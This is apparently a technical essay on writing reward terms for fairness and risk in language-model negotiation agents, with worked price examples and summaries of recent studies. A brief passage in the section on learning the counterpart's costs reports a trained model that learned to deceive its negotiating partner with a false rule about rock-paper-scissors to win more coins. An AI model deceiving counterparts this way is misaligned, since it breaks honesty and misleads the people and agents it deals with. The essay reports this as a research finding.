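The values of *a* and *b* vary from person to person and seem to depend on the situation. De Jong and colleagues collected 160 usable surveys about imaginary ultimatum games. The average offer was about 45% when the sum was €10 and about 25% when it was €100,000. When the proposer was ten times richer than the other player, the average offer for the €10 game rose to about 65%. The Fehr-Schmidt formula never recommends giving away more than half, so they divide each party's payoff by a priority before comparing the two. If the seller's priority is four times the buyer's, the "equal" split of $40 gives the seller $32 and the buyer $8. A large firm that buys from struggling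 suppliers might want a weighting like this.

A language model may already have preferences of this kind before any negotiation training. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate an *a* of about 0.454 and a *b* of about 0.542 for a Gemma model, whereas in humans *a* is usually larger than *b*. Taken literally, this *b* means that Gemma prefers an even split. However, an *a* of 0.454 implies refusing any offer below 24% of the sum, while the model accepted any positive offer, so the formula doesn't describe its behaviour very well.

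### A weight on the counterpart's payoff

A simpler reward adds a fraction *w* of the seller's payoff to the buyer's:

*U* = *x* + *wy*

When the two sides are negotiating only over price, this equals (1 − *w*)*x* + 40*w*. For any *w* below 1, the agent earns the highest reward by taking all $40. At 1 the price doesn't affect its reward, and above 1 it earns the most by giving everything away. No value of *w* rewards an even split more than every other split.

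The weight matters more when a request costs one side more than it benefits the other. Suppose the price is settled and the buyer can still ask for gift wrapping, which is worth $2 to the principal and costs the seller $6. A selfish agent asks for it. With *w* at 0.5, the request changes the reward by 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent doesn't ask.

When the buyer is ahead, inequity aversion works much like this weight, since the formula can be rewritten as (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*. When the buyer is behind, the formula becomes (1 + *a*)*x* − *ay*, which rewards the agent for the seller's losses. A principal who simply wishes the other side well should therefore choose the weight.

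A generous weight is dangerous if the counterpart doesn't share it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of language models on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to setting *w* to 1. In each round of their game, two players divided ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player knew only part of what determined these values, so they exchanged messages before claiming coins. The best joint strategy is to give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 points per round.

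Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 points each when they played together, while models trained only on their own rewards claimed every coin and averaged 27.5. When one of each kind played together, the model trained on the sum averaged 17.5 points and the other averaged 50.6.

Piche and colleagues got better results by making the agent's concern for the other player conditional. Their method, Advantage Alignment, pushes the agent to help the other player after rounds that went well for the agent, and to work against the other player after rounds that went badly. These agents averaged 41.6 points with one another. Against selfish agents, they averaged 26.2 points and their opponents averaged 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. An agent that meets a seller only once also has less history to respond to.

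### The worst-off party, the Nash product and Kalai-Smorodinsky

Several other rules score a deal using both sides' surpluses. The egalitarian rule uses the smaller surplus as the reward. The Nash product multiplies the two. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) defines the Nash solution as the deal that maximises the product of each side's gain over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, as *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains.

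If price is the only issue, all three lead to $80 for the $100 buyer. A plain sum of the surpluses doesn't favor any price, because it is the same at each one. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) gives an example in which payoffs of 4 and 4 have the same sum as payoffs of 2 and 6, but a product of 16 instead of 12.

The rules disagree once a contract has several terms and a concession can cost one side more than the other gains. Suppose a buyer and a seller can choose between five contracts:

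| Contract | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Sum | Product | Smaller surplus | Smaller fraction of own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $4 | **54** | 200 | 4 | 15% |
| B | $36 | $10 | 46 | **360** | 10 | 38% |
| C | $26 | $13 | 39 | 338 | 13 | **50%** |
| D | $16 | $16 | 32 | 256 | **16** | 32% |
| E | $2 | $26 | 28 | 52 | 2 | 4% |

The sum selects A, the Nash product selects B, and the egalitarian rule selects D. C is the closest match to Kalai-Smorodinsky, with the buyer getting 52% of its best result and the seller 50%. A buyer with *a* and *b* both at 0.75 would choose B, although D is perfectly equal, because moving from B to D costs the buyer $20 and gives the seller only $6. The switch at *b* = 0.5 applies only when every dollar the buyer gives up reaches the seller.

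If contract E became unavailable, the seller's best result would fall from $26 to $16, and Kalai-Smorodinsky would select B instead of C. The Nash product would still select B. According to *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, the main difference between them is that removing irrelevant options doesn't affect the Nash solution, while Kalai-Smorodinsky guarantees that nobody loses when there is more to divide. Because Kalai-Smorodinsky depends on the seller's best result, a seller could gain by exaggerating that result to an agent trained on it.

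The choice of units can also change which deal a rule selects. If the seller's surplus were recorded in points worth 50 cents each, every number in its column would double, and the egalitarian rule would select C instead of D. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices wouldn't change. Inequity aversion and weighted sums also depend on the units, so like the egalitarian rule they need a common one, such as dollars. That is hard to find when one side is bargaining over holidays and the other over salaries.

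An agent trained on one of these rules alone would behave more like a mediator than a representative. The Nash product is 300 at both $70 and $90, although $70 is clearly better for the buyer. A designer who wants the agent to take its principal's side still needs a financial term. The product can also favor a deal when the bargaining range is empty. If the item costs $110 and the buyer has $100, a deal at $105 loses each side $5, but −5 times −5 is 25, which scores higher than no deal. The reward should use the product only when both surpluses are positive.

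### How an outside option moves the fair price

If another shop sells the item for $90, the Nash product is (90 − *p*)(*p* − 60), which is highest at *p* = $75, the middle of the new bargaining range. The buyer now pays $25 less than its $100 budget, compared with $20 less when it had no alternative. If the seller also has another customer willing to pay $70, the range runs from $70 to $90 and the fair price returns to $80.

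With inequity aversion, the price the agent prefers depends on which payoffs the designer compares. Suppose *b* is 0.75. If *x* is the surplus measured from the $90 reservation price, the agent prefers a price of $75. If *x* is the amount saved out of $100, a price of $75 leaves the buyer $10 ahead of the seller, so the agent prefers $80. A purchasing department will probably think it deserves the benefit of its other quotes, but someone buying from a friend may not want the friend to earn less because a shop has a sale.

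Researchers often set the no-deal point to zero. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), for example, measures how far each agreement lies from the Nash solution and assumes that both sides get zero without a deal. This works if each side's outside option has already been subtracted from its utility. Otherwise, the calculated Nash solution is wrong, and in the $90 example it would put the fair price $5 too high.

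### Finding out what the counterpart gains

Software that simulates a negotiation knows the seller's cost, so it can calculate any of these terms exactly. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) points out that other parties' rewards are available in simulation but rarely outside it. After training, the agent no longer needs to calculate its reward, but it still has to guess the seller's cost to act fairly. The even-split price is $80 if the cost is $60 and $90 if the cost is $80. Training can teach the agent to infer the cost from the seller's words and offers, as long as the software uses the true cost in the reward without showing it to the agent.

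Mohamed and colleagues avoid using others' rewards even in training. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what they are doing. In one of their games, where agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much with this method as it did when inequity-averse agents saw the true rewards. But all the agents in the main experiments valued the same things, whereas buyers and sellers trade because they value things differently. A buyer who values an item at $100 and applied that valuation to the seller would think that anyone selling it for $75 was losing $25.

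Bidding agents have long tried to estimate an opponent's preferences from its offers, and *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) uses machine learning to do so for an agent that seeks good joint outcomes. But *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) found that an agent that cooperated based on a wrong model of its opponent earned more for the opponent than for itself.

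Even an estimate that is right on average can make an unfair deal look fair. Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be $60 or $80, and the buyer pays $85. Using the average cost of $70, both sides appear to gain $15. In fact, the seller gains either $25 or $5, so the two sides' gains always differ by $10. With *a* and *b* at 0.75, the buyer's true utility is 7.5 instead of 15. The designer can fix this by calculating the fairness term for each possible cost and then averaging the results.

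If the agent asks the seller about costs, the seller has a reason to lie. An agent that aims for an even split raises its price by 50 cents for every dollar the seller adds to its stated cost. A seller whose cost is $60 but who claims $80 gets $90, and the agent calculates that both sides gained $10.

Language models can learn this kind of deception without instruction. Piche and colleagues trained a model to negotiate with a fixed GPT-OSS-120B over coins whose value to each player depended on a game of rock-paper-scissors. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, said that it therefore valued the coins more, and asked GPT-OSS-120B to take fewer, which it agreed to do. A designer can limit the damage by relying on costs that the agent can check, such as published wholesale prices, and by capping how much the agent may give up for fairness.

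### A used-car seller that aims for an even split

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) includes fairness in both the agent's reward and its search for the next offer. The agent is selling a used car and can't accept less than $12,500, while the buyer can't pay more than $13,500, so a price of $13,000 divides the $1,000 surplus equally.

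The agent doesn't know the buyer's limit, so it estimates how much surplus is available, calculates the even split, and updates the estimate as offers come in. At each turn, GPT-3.5 generates five plausible offers. A search program then explores how the negotiation might continue, and a small neural network rates the positions the search reaches. The agent makes the offer with the highest rating, and GPT-3.5 puts it into words. Shea and Yu trained only the small network, on 200 simulated games, which took about an hour.

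The network's reward starts from the worst-off party's gain, after subtracting the $100 that Shea and Yu assume each side gets from no deal. If the agent gets at least an even split, the reward is positive. If it gets less, the reward has the same size but is negative. The change of sign lets the agent distinguish a price that favours the buyer from one that favours the seller:

| Price | Worst-off party's gain over no deal | Seller's reward |
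|---|---|---|
| $13,250 | $150 | 150 |
| $13,000 | $400 | 400 |
| $12,900 | $300 | −300 |
| $12,750 | $150 | −150 |
| $12,600 | $0 | 0 |

The rule ranks the lower prices in the wrong order. A price of $12,900 is fairer than $12,600 and earns the seller $300 more, but it gets a lower reward. This may not matter while the agent can still get $13,000, which has the highest reward, but the rule guides the agent poorly once the buyer refuses to pay that much. Penalising the seller's shortfall from the even split would correct the order.

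Shea and Yu tested the agent in 100 simulated negotiations against a GPT-4 buyer. Their fairness score is 0 for an even split and −1 when one side gets the whole surplus.

| Seller | Average deal price | Seller's average gain | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $12,644 | $144 | −0.88 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | $13,224 | $724 | −0.68 |
| GPT-4 | $12,968 | $468 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4 with feedback from self-play | $13,242 | $742 | −0.54 |
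| Fair agent without the learned search | $13,042 | $542 | −0.36 |
| Full fair agent | $13,062 | $562 | −0.12 |

More than half of the full agent's deals were exactly even. GPT-4's average price was also close to $13,000, but only because its deals favouring the buyer offset those favouring the seller. The offline agent's reward also favoured equal payoffs, but the agent had learned from recorded Craigslist-style haggling, and in this new setting its deals were among the least fair.

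In a second test, 30 people each bargained with the fair agent and with GPT-4. The fair agent's average price was $13,032, compared with $12,702 for GPT-4, and its fairness score was −0.30, compared with −0.61. The fair agent therefore earned its principal $532 per deal, while GPT-4 earned $202. Participants complained that GPT-4 gave in too easily, so here the fairness target made the seller tougher. They rated the two similarly as negotiators, at 4.10 for the fair agent and 3.97 for GPT-4 out of 5. Shea and Yu didn't train a seller on profit alone, so the test doesn't show how much profit a firm would give up by choosing the fair agent.

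This test can't show whether fairness leads to more deals, because Shea and Yu removed conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable price, which they considered irrational or a misunderstanding. All of these conversations were with GPT-4. They also removed conversations in which their own agent misread or misstated a price, including every case where it agreed to sell below its limit, even though a firm using the agent would bear those losses.

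They then tested the agent against buyers programmed to insist on keeping between 50% and 80% of their estimate of the surplus. The average fairness score stayed between −0.09 and −0.15. However, these buyers recalculated the surplus after each turn and raised their offers. A buyer who refused to raise its offer would do much better. After eight offers of its own, the agent drops its price to $12,600 and stays there until the buyer accepts or leaves, so a buyer who waits gets $900 of the $1,000 surplus.

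### Fairness rewards in recent language models

Few of the language-model negotiators from 2025 and 2026 have a fairness term in their reward. Liu and colleagues, Tabacof and Joglekar, and Hua and colleagues all reward only the agent's own result. The clearest example of a fairness reward for a negotiator that writes its own dialogue is in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which used the Fehr-Schmidt formula directly, with *a* and *b* both set to 0.75.

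The summed rewards that Piche and colleagues tested are similar to a fairness term. So is the reward in *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), in which language models with conflicting views try to agree on an answer. A separate judge model scores how well the result serves collective values, and failure to agree earns 0. Training mostly eliminated the worst negotiations without improving the best ones. This kind of reward doesn't require knowing anyone's costs, but it makes the judge's criteria for a good outcome part of the agent's objective.

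Designers can also teach fairness by example. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) defines a utility function that gives weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way, calculates the best choices under it, and trains GPT-4o to imitate them. The examples came from a prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two choices. Calculating the best move at every turn of a long negotiation would be much harder.

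Researchers now measure fairness more often than they reward it. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) ran language models through 160 buying and selling tasks and counted the agreements that were both close to Pareto-efficient and fair. Claude reached close-to-efficient agreements in 21.2% of tasks, but agreements that were also fair in only 8.5%. GPT-5.4's figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. The fairness test was somewhat lenient, requiring the product of the two sides' shares to be at least 0.20. For the $60 item, any price from about $71 to $89 would pass.

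## Writing the risk term

The financial and fairness terms score a negotiation after it ends. During the negotiation, the agent has to choose between offers that may fail, and two principals with the same budget can want it to choose differently.

Suppose the $100 buyer has no other seller and can make one final offer. The seller has a 50% chance of accepting $70 and a 90% chance of accepting $85. The buyer would gain $30 if the seller accepted $70 and $15 if the seller accepted $85, so the average gains are $15 and $13.50. An agent rewarded in dollars offers $70. Many people would offer $85, and the designer should find out why before adding anything to the reward.

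### Separating the risks

The reward may leave out a cost of failing to reach a deal. If the principal needs the item by Friday and would lose $20 without it, offering $70 earns an average of $5 (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20), while offering $85 earns an average of $11.50. Plain averaging now favours the safer offer. The $20 belongs in the no-deal payoff, and a designer who also added a risk term to account for that loss would count it twice.

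The principal may also be unsure what the item is worth. Suppose a used machine is equally likely to be worth $150 or $50 to the buyer. A buyer who pays $80 will either gain $70 or lose $30, for an average gain of $20. To teach an agent about this risk, the training software has to draw the true value after the deal and calculate the reward from it. If the software uses the average value of $100 instead, the agent's reward never reflects the possible $30 loss, so the agent can't learn to avoid that risk.

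Uncertain quality can also prevent deals. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, trained a buyer and a seller to trade items of two qualities, which only the seller could see. A good item was worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, and a poor one was worth 0.1 and 0.3, so both could gain from every trade. Agreement was less likely when the two qualities were about equally common. When they were exactly equally common, an item was worth 0.45 to the buyer on average, so a price between 0.4 and 0.45 would have been acceptable to both, but the agents often failed to find one.

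Finally, results vary from one negotiation to the next. This matters a lot to someone buying one item, but for a firm that buys thousands, most of the variation cancels out.

### Three formulas for caution

The agent's reward can be a concave function of the principal's payoff, so that each extra dollar adds less reward than the one before. With a square root, a gain of $15 gives a reward of 3.87 and a gain of $30 gives only 5.48. The average reward is 2.74 for offering $70 and 3.49 for offering $85, so the agent offers $85. Squaring these averages gives the certainty equivalents, the guaranteed gains the agent would value as much as each gamble. They are $7.50 for the $70 offer and $12.15 for the $85 offer.

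A square root doesn't work for losses, such as overpaying for the machine. Exponential utility does. If *x* is the payoff and *r* measures caution, then

*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*rx*)

certainty equivalent = −(1/*r*) ln E[*e*^(−*rx*)]

where E means the average. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use this formula with *r* at 0.01 per dollar, which makes an even chance of $100 or nothing worth about $38. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's choices don't depend on how much money it already has. It therefore doesn't matter whether the designer measures gains from the budget or from the reservation price, as long as the no-deal payoff uses the same starting point. An agent with *r* at 0.01 still offers $70 for the original item, and it switches to $85 at about 0.015. It would value the used machine at $88 and refuse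 to pay $95.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

score = average payoff − *λ* × variance

The variance is 225 for the $70 offer and 20.25 for the $85 offer. With *λ* at 0.01, the scores are 12.75 and 13.30. But the penalty is as large for an unusually good result as for an equally unusual bad one. With *λ* at 0.1, offering $70 scores −7.5, which is worse than the 0 for walking away. An agent choosing between those two would walk away, even though the $70 offer can't lose the principal any money.

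Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at bad results. It is the average payoff over the worst fraction *q* of cases:

| Measure | Offer $70 | Offer $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | $15 | $13.50 |
| Certainty equivalent, square root | $7.50 | $12.15 |
| Variance penalty, *λ* = 0.01 | 12.75 | 13.30 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | $0 | $12 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | $0 | $7.50 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $0 | $0 |

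CVaR favours the $85 offer when *q* is between 10% and 90%. When *q* is 10% or lower, CVaR is the same for both offers, because their worst cases are all failures.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give two definitions of CVaR. One averages all the outcomes at or below a cut-off. The other chooses a threshold *t* to make the following as large as possible:

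*t* − E[max(*t* − *x*, 0)]/*q*

The cut-off definition and the threshold formula agree when outcomes vary smoothly, but negotiations often end in exactly the same result, such as zero, and then the two can differ. For the worst 20% of cases with the $85 offer, the cut-off is $15. Every outcome is at or below $15, so the cut-off definition averages all of them and gives $13.50. The threshold formula gives the correct $7.50. A designer should also check how a paper states the risk level, since Schmid and colleagues would describe the worst 10% as a level of 0.9 and Liu, Wu and colleagues as 0.1.

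### What an end-of-episode reward can express

Concave utility is the only one of the three risk terms that works as an ordinary reward. With a square-root utility, for example, the reward for a $30 gain is √30 regardless of how other negotiations went, and training maximises the average reward. Variance and CVaR depend on the whole distribution of results that a policy produces, so neither can be calculated from a single negotiation.

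No fixed table of rewards for individual outcomes can avoid this. If one policy always gains $30, another never gains anything, and a third gains $30 half the time, any table with a higher reward for $30 than for nothing must rank the third policy between the other two. But the third policy's CVaR over the worst 50% of cases is 0, the same as that of the policy that never gains anything. With *λ* at 0.1, its score after the variance penalty is −7.5, which is worse than never gaining anything.

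Designers can still train on these measures by letting the reward change as the agent learns. While *t* is fixed, *t* − max(*t* − *x*, 0)/*q* is an ordinary concave reward that penalises each dollar below *t* and adds nothing for dollars above it. The software adjusts *t* to the agent's recent results, trains the agent a little more, and repeats. For the variance penalty, the software can use the reward *x* − *λ*(*x* − *c*)² and keep *c* equal to the agent's current average.

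A theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) seems to rule out even the square root. It applies to rewards that depend only on the current state and action and add up over time. If two such rewards rank every possible history in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale (the proof assumes that the agent discounts each later step by a factor of at least 0.5). So no reward of this kind can turn total earnings into their square root, or into an exponential utility. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the current state may not record.

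A single negotiation falls under an exception that Skalse and Abate allow. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state, the designer can transform the total in any way. A negotiation has this shape if the state includes the whole transcript. Skalse and Abate object that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward wouldn't carry over to another. This is less of a problem in negotiation, because the money arrives all at once and the designer only needs to transform the final payoff.

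The problem returns if the agent makes several purchases in one episode. Suppose the software gives a reward after each purchase equal to the square root of the gain. Two gains of $15 earn a total reward of 7.75, while gains of $30 and $0 earn 5.48, although the principal is $30 better off either way. If the principal cares about the total gain, the software should give a single reward at the end of the episode, equal to the square root of that total.

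Skalse and Abate also prove that this kind of reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which limits the fairness term too. Suppose the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10 in half of their deals, and the buyer gains $10 and the seller $30 in the rest. Both average $20, but a reward equal to the smaller gain in each deal is always 10. A designer who wants to maximise the smaller of the two long-run average gains needs a special training algorithm.

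### One negotiation and a thousand

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 of these purchases in independent negotiations. Offering $70 each time yields about $15,000, with a standard deviation of $474. Offering $85 yields about $13,500, with a standard deviation of $142. The $70 policy earns more about 99.9% of the time. An agent trained on the square root of each gain would still offer $85, costing the firm around $1,500.

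Caution loses its advantage long before a thousand deals. If the principal has square-root utility for the total and must make the same offer every time, $85 is the better offer for up to three negotiations, but $70 is slightly better for four.

This depends on the negotiations being independent. If the results of each pair of negotiations had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for the $70 policy would rise from $474 to about $4,765. Results could be correlated if many sellers used the same language model, or if a shortage made all of them stubborn at once. A firm whose negotiations are correlated has more reason to be cautious, but it should still judge the risk by its effect on the total.

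### How caution changes the split

Caution can also worsen the terms an agent gets. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's 1981 theorem that, under Nash's solution, a party that becomes more risk-averse gets a smaller share. The same holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The $100 buyer and the seller have $40 to divide. If both value money in a straight line, the Nash product is *x*(40 − *x*), which is highest when the buyer gets $20. If the buyer has square-root utility, the product is √*x* (40 − *x*). Setting its slope to zero gives

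1/(2*x*) = 1/(40 − *x*)

so *x* = 40/3. The buyer's share falls to $13.33 and the price rises from $80 to $86.67. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives the buyer $15.28. With exponential utility and *r* at 0.02, the buyer keeps about $18 under Nash's solution, so the loss depends heavily on the curve.

Rausser and Simon argue that the theorem is fragile, because the result depends on how a party feels about breakdown and other bad outcomes. Suppose the buyer's reward counts each dollar of gain in full up to $20 and at half value after that, so a gain of $30 is worth 25. Offering $70 then earns an average reward of 12.5 and offering $85 earns 13.5, so the agent makes the safer offer of $85. The Nash solution still gives it $20, because the reward curve is straight for gains below $20. A designer who wants some caution without weakening the agent's position could start with a reward like this one.

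There is also an exception when the deal itself is risky. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982), an agreement can leave a party worse off than no deal, so a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will agree. For example, a risk-neutral buyer would pay $80 for the used machine under Nash's solution. With *r* at 0.01, the buyer would pay about $74.50, because a deal at $80 isn't attractive enough to make up for the chance of a $30 loss. The cautious buyer also misses some deals that the risk-neutral buyer could make, such as when the seller's cost is $90.

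Nash's solution doesn't specify who makes which offer when. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* studies players who take turns making offers and lose value through delay. It finds that risk aversion can raise a player's payoff in this game, even when both sides have complete information. A designer therefore can't work out from theory alone how much a cautious agent will lose, especially when the counterpart has to guess how cautious the agent is.

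### Caution in trained and programmed negotiators

Schmid and colleagues tested the theorem with two learning agents that divided a grid by walking over its cells. Each agent's share was the fraction of cells it had covered when time ran out. If either stepped on a cell the other had already claimed, the episode ended and both got −1.

The reward stayed the same for every level of caution. The agents learned the whole distribution of results for each move, rather than only the average, and chose the move with the best CVaR. After 120,000 episodes, an agent's share tended to fall as it became more cautious and to rise as the other agent became more cautious. This matches the theorem's direction, but the setting was far from ordinary haggling because the agents couldn't talk and a single wrong step by either one ended the bargaining.

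If the agent has learned the whole distribution of results, a designer can add caution after training and adjust it without retraining. However, the agent needs good estimates of rare results.

Caution can also go directly into the rule for making offers. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues (2016), in *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains*, simulated groups of travellers negotiating with a hotel over price, meals, rooms and other terms. From the packages that met their current demands, cautious members proposed the one the hotel seemed most likely to accept. Risk-seeking members proposed the one they liked best, and neutral members considered both. A mixed team had two neutral members, one cautious and one risk-seeking. The table gives the teams' joint utility when the travellers had dissimilar preferences:

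| Hotel's strategy | Cautious team | Neutral team | Mixed team | Risk-seeking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes very little (Agent K) | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.228 | 0.060 |
| Matches concessions | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.247 |
| Concedes late | 0.245 | 0.271 | 0.265 | 0.294 |
| Concedes early | 0.373 | 0.475 | 0.452 | 0.566 |

The risk-seeking team did best against the three hotels that would eventually give way, but many of its negotiations with Agent K failed. The right amount of boldness depended on the counterpart, even though the travellers' preferences hadn't changed. An agent rewarded only for its average gain could learn this from experience, so a designer shouldn't add a risk term just because some counterparts are stubborn.

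### Risk-sensitive training of language models

Recent work on risk-sensitive language models mostly concerns tasks other than negotiation. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR to reduce rare harmful outputs. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) builds CVaR into the training of web agents, and *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a risk measure across the steps of an agent's work, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

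Liu, Wu and colleagues trained one model to work at many levels of caution. They paired each training prompt with a randomly chosen *q*, and a small network learned the matching threshold *t*. The user can then choose *q* without retraining. On models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the method performed about as well as training a separate model for each level. Feeding *q* into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt. A negotiation agent could use the same method to serve both a cautious household and a large firm.

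However, CVaR would need care in negotiation because the worst outcomes may all be failures to reach a deal. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on Amazon products failed to reach a deal in 8% of its tests, so its CVaR over the worst 5% would be about zero however good its other deals were. The training signal can also vanish if the software runs eight negotiations and learns only from the worst two. If both ended without a deal, they earn the same reward, so the agent has nothing to compare. A larger *q* helps, as does a concave utility, which also uses the successful negotiations.

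Dhoot and colleagues trained risk aversion as a character trait, to make it easier to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a frozen copy of a model, and trained another copy to respond to open-ended decisions as the frozen copy would. The two Gemma models learned the trait much better than the two Qwen models did.

The trait carried over only weakly to money held for another user, which is the main concern for a negotiation agent. The largest Gemma model was also too cautious on every item in a test of gambles that the target character would find almost equally attractive. All four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, which could make a negotiator settle too early. Training a general attitude to risk may therefore change an agent's conduct in ways the principal didn't ask for.

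### Asking principals about risk

The designer still has to find out how cautious the principal is. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asked a language model how much it would pay to enter a gamble with given chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. The agent could similarly ask the principal which guaranteed saving would be as good as an even chance of saving $30 or nothing. An answer of $15 means that the principal cares only about the average, while $7.50 fits square-root utility and about $12.80 fits exponential utility with *r* at 0.02.

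Questions about small sums can give misleading answers about large ones. Someone whose *r* was 0.02 would value an even chance of $1 million or nothing at about $35. One of Dhoot and colleagues' test items has the same problem. The agent has $70,000 and can choose an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses the $70,000 if the gamble fails. With *r* at 0.01, the correct answer is the first gamble, although its average gain is $14,280 and the second's is $678,800. That choice may suit their safety purpose, but few businesses would want an agent that made it.

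A firm should therefore answer with all its purchases in mind. For example, a firm that expects to save about $15,000 this year might say that an even chance of $14,000 or $16,000 is as good as a guaranteed $14,990, which implies an *r* of about 0.00002. At that level, the uncertainty of a single $70 offer reduces its value by less than a cent, so the agent should make the offer. The person answering also needs to consider the firm's other income and debts, which the agent usually can't see. For someone spending most of their savings on one used machine, that deal is nearly the whole portfolio, so much more caution makes sense.

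## Setting the weights and combining the terms

A designer who has written a financial term, a fairness term and a risk term still needs a single number for training. The usual starting point is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁ · money + *w*₂ · fairness + *w*₃ · risk

The software must be able to calculate the risk term from one negotiation. For example, the term could be the dollars by which the saving falls short of a target, counted as a negative. The weights mean nothing until the designer has fixed the unit and range of each term, so weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 don't by themselves show that money matters most.

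### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose the $100 buyer's designer leaves risk out for now and weights money at 0.7 and fairness at 0.3. The money term is the saving divided by $40, the most the buyer can save. The fairness term is 1 for an even split and falls linearly to 0 when one side gets the whole surplus. The agent then gets the highest reward by paying $60.

Later the firm starts buying more expensive products, on which it can save up to $200. An engineer changes the divisor from 40 to 200 so that the money term still runs from 0 to 1:

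| Result | Saving | Fairness | Reward, saving ÷ 40 | Reward, saving ÷ 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.14 |
| $70 | $30 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.255 |
| $80 | $20 | 1 | 0.65 | **0.37** |
| $90 | $10 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| No deal | $0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The agent now aims for $80, so the firm pays $20 more for the same item even though the weights are the same. With the old divisor, moving from a one-sided deal to an even one was worth $17.14 to the agent, less than the $20 it costs. With the new divisor, the same move is worth $85.71.

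The table also shows that a formula that checks only for equality treats no deal as perfectly fair, because both sides gain nothing. With the new divisor, the agent would rather walk away than buy the item for $60. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, simulated ultimatum-game players who got a fairness bonus whenever both sides received the same amount, even if it was nothing. When the players cared almost only about the bonus, responders were about equally likely to choose each of three demands, the highest of which made even an equal offer fail. Giving no deal a fairness score of 0 avoids rewarding the agent for failing to agree.

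The size of the bonus in that game works like a second weight. If the bonus is *r* and the players put a weight of *ω* on fairness and 1 − *ω* on money, their choices depend on *ωr*/(1 − *ω*). Doubling *r* therefore has about the same effect as raising *ω* from 0.5 to 0.67.

The simplest safeguard is to measure money in dollars and set *w*₁ to 1. Then *w*₂ is the dollar value of one point of fairness, and the designer can ask whether the principal would pay that much for it.

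Scaling can also set weights between tasks. Hua and colleagues map the results in all six of their environments to a range from 0 to 1, partly to combine the scores and choose which version of a model to keep. In a plain average, a gain of 0.1 in calendar scheduling counts as much as a gain of 0.1 in price haggling, even if the principal values them differently.

Designers can test weights before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on search agents, describes a reward that adds 0.25 times a retrieval score to the final answer's score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so an answer that scores 1 always outranks one that scores 0, but the retrieval score can reverse the order of two answers whose scores are less than 0.25 apart. The researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and checked how often the rankings changed. A negotiation designer could do the same with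 saved transcripts and show the principal some of the pairs whose order changed.

A reward term with a small weight can still dominate some training updates. If all eight runs of a scenario end without a deal, their rewards differ only in the minor terms, and GRPO divides those differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A politeness bonus of 0.01 can then change the model as much as a large saving does in another group.

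### Asking the principal for trade-offs

The most direct way to set the fairness weight is to ask the principal how much they would give up to turn a deal that leaves the seller with nothing into an even one. If the answer is $12, the agent should still push for $60, since reaching an even split through the price would cost the principal $20. But it should accept slower delivery if that costs the principal $3 and makes the deal half a point fairer, because that gain in fairness is worth $6.

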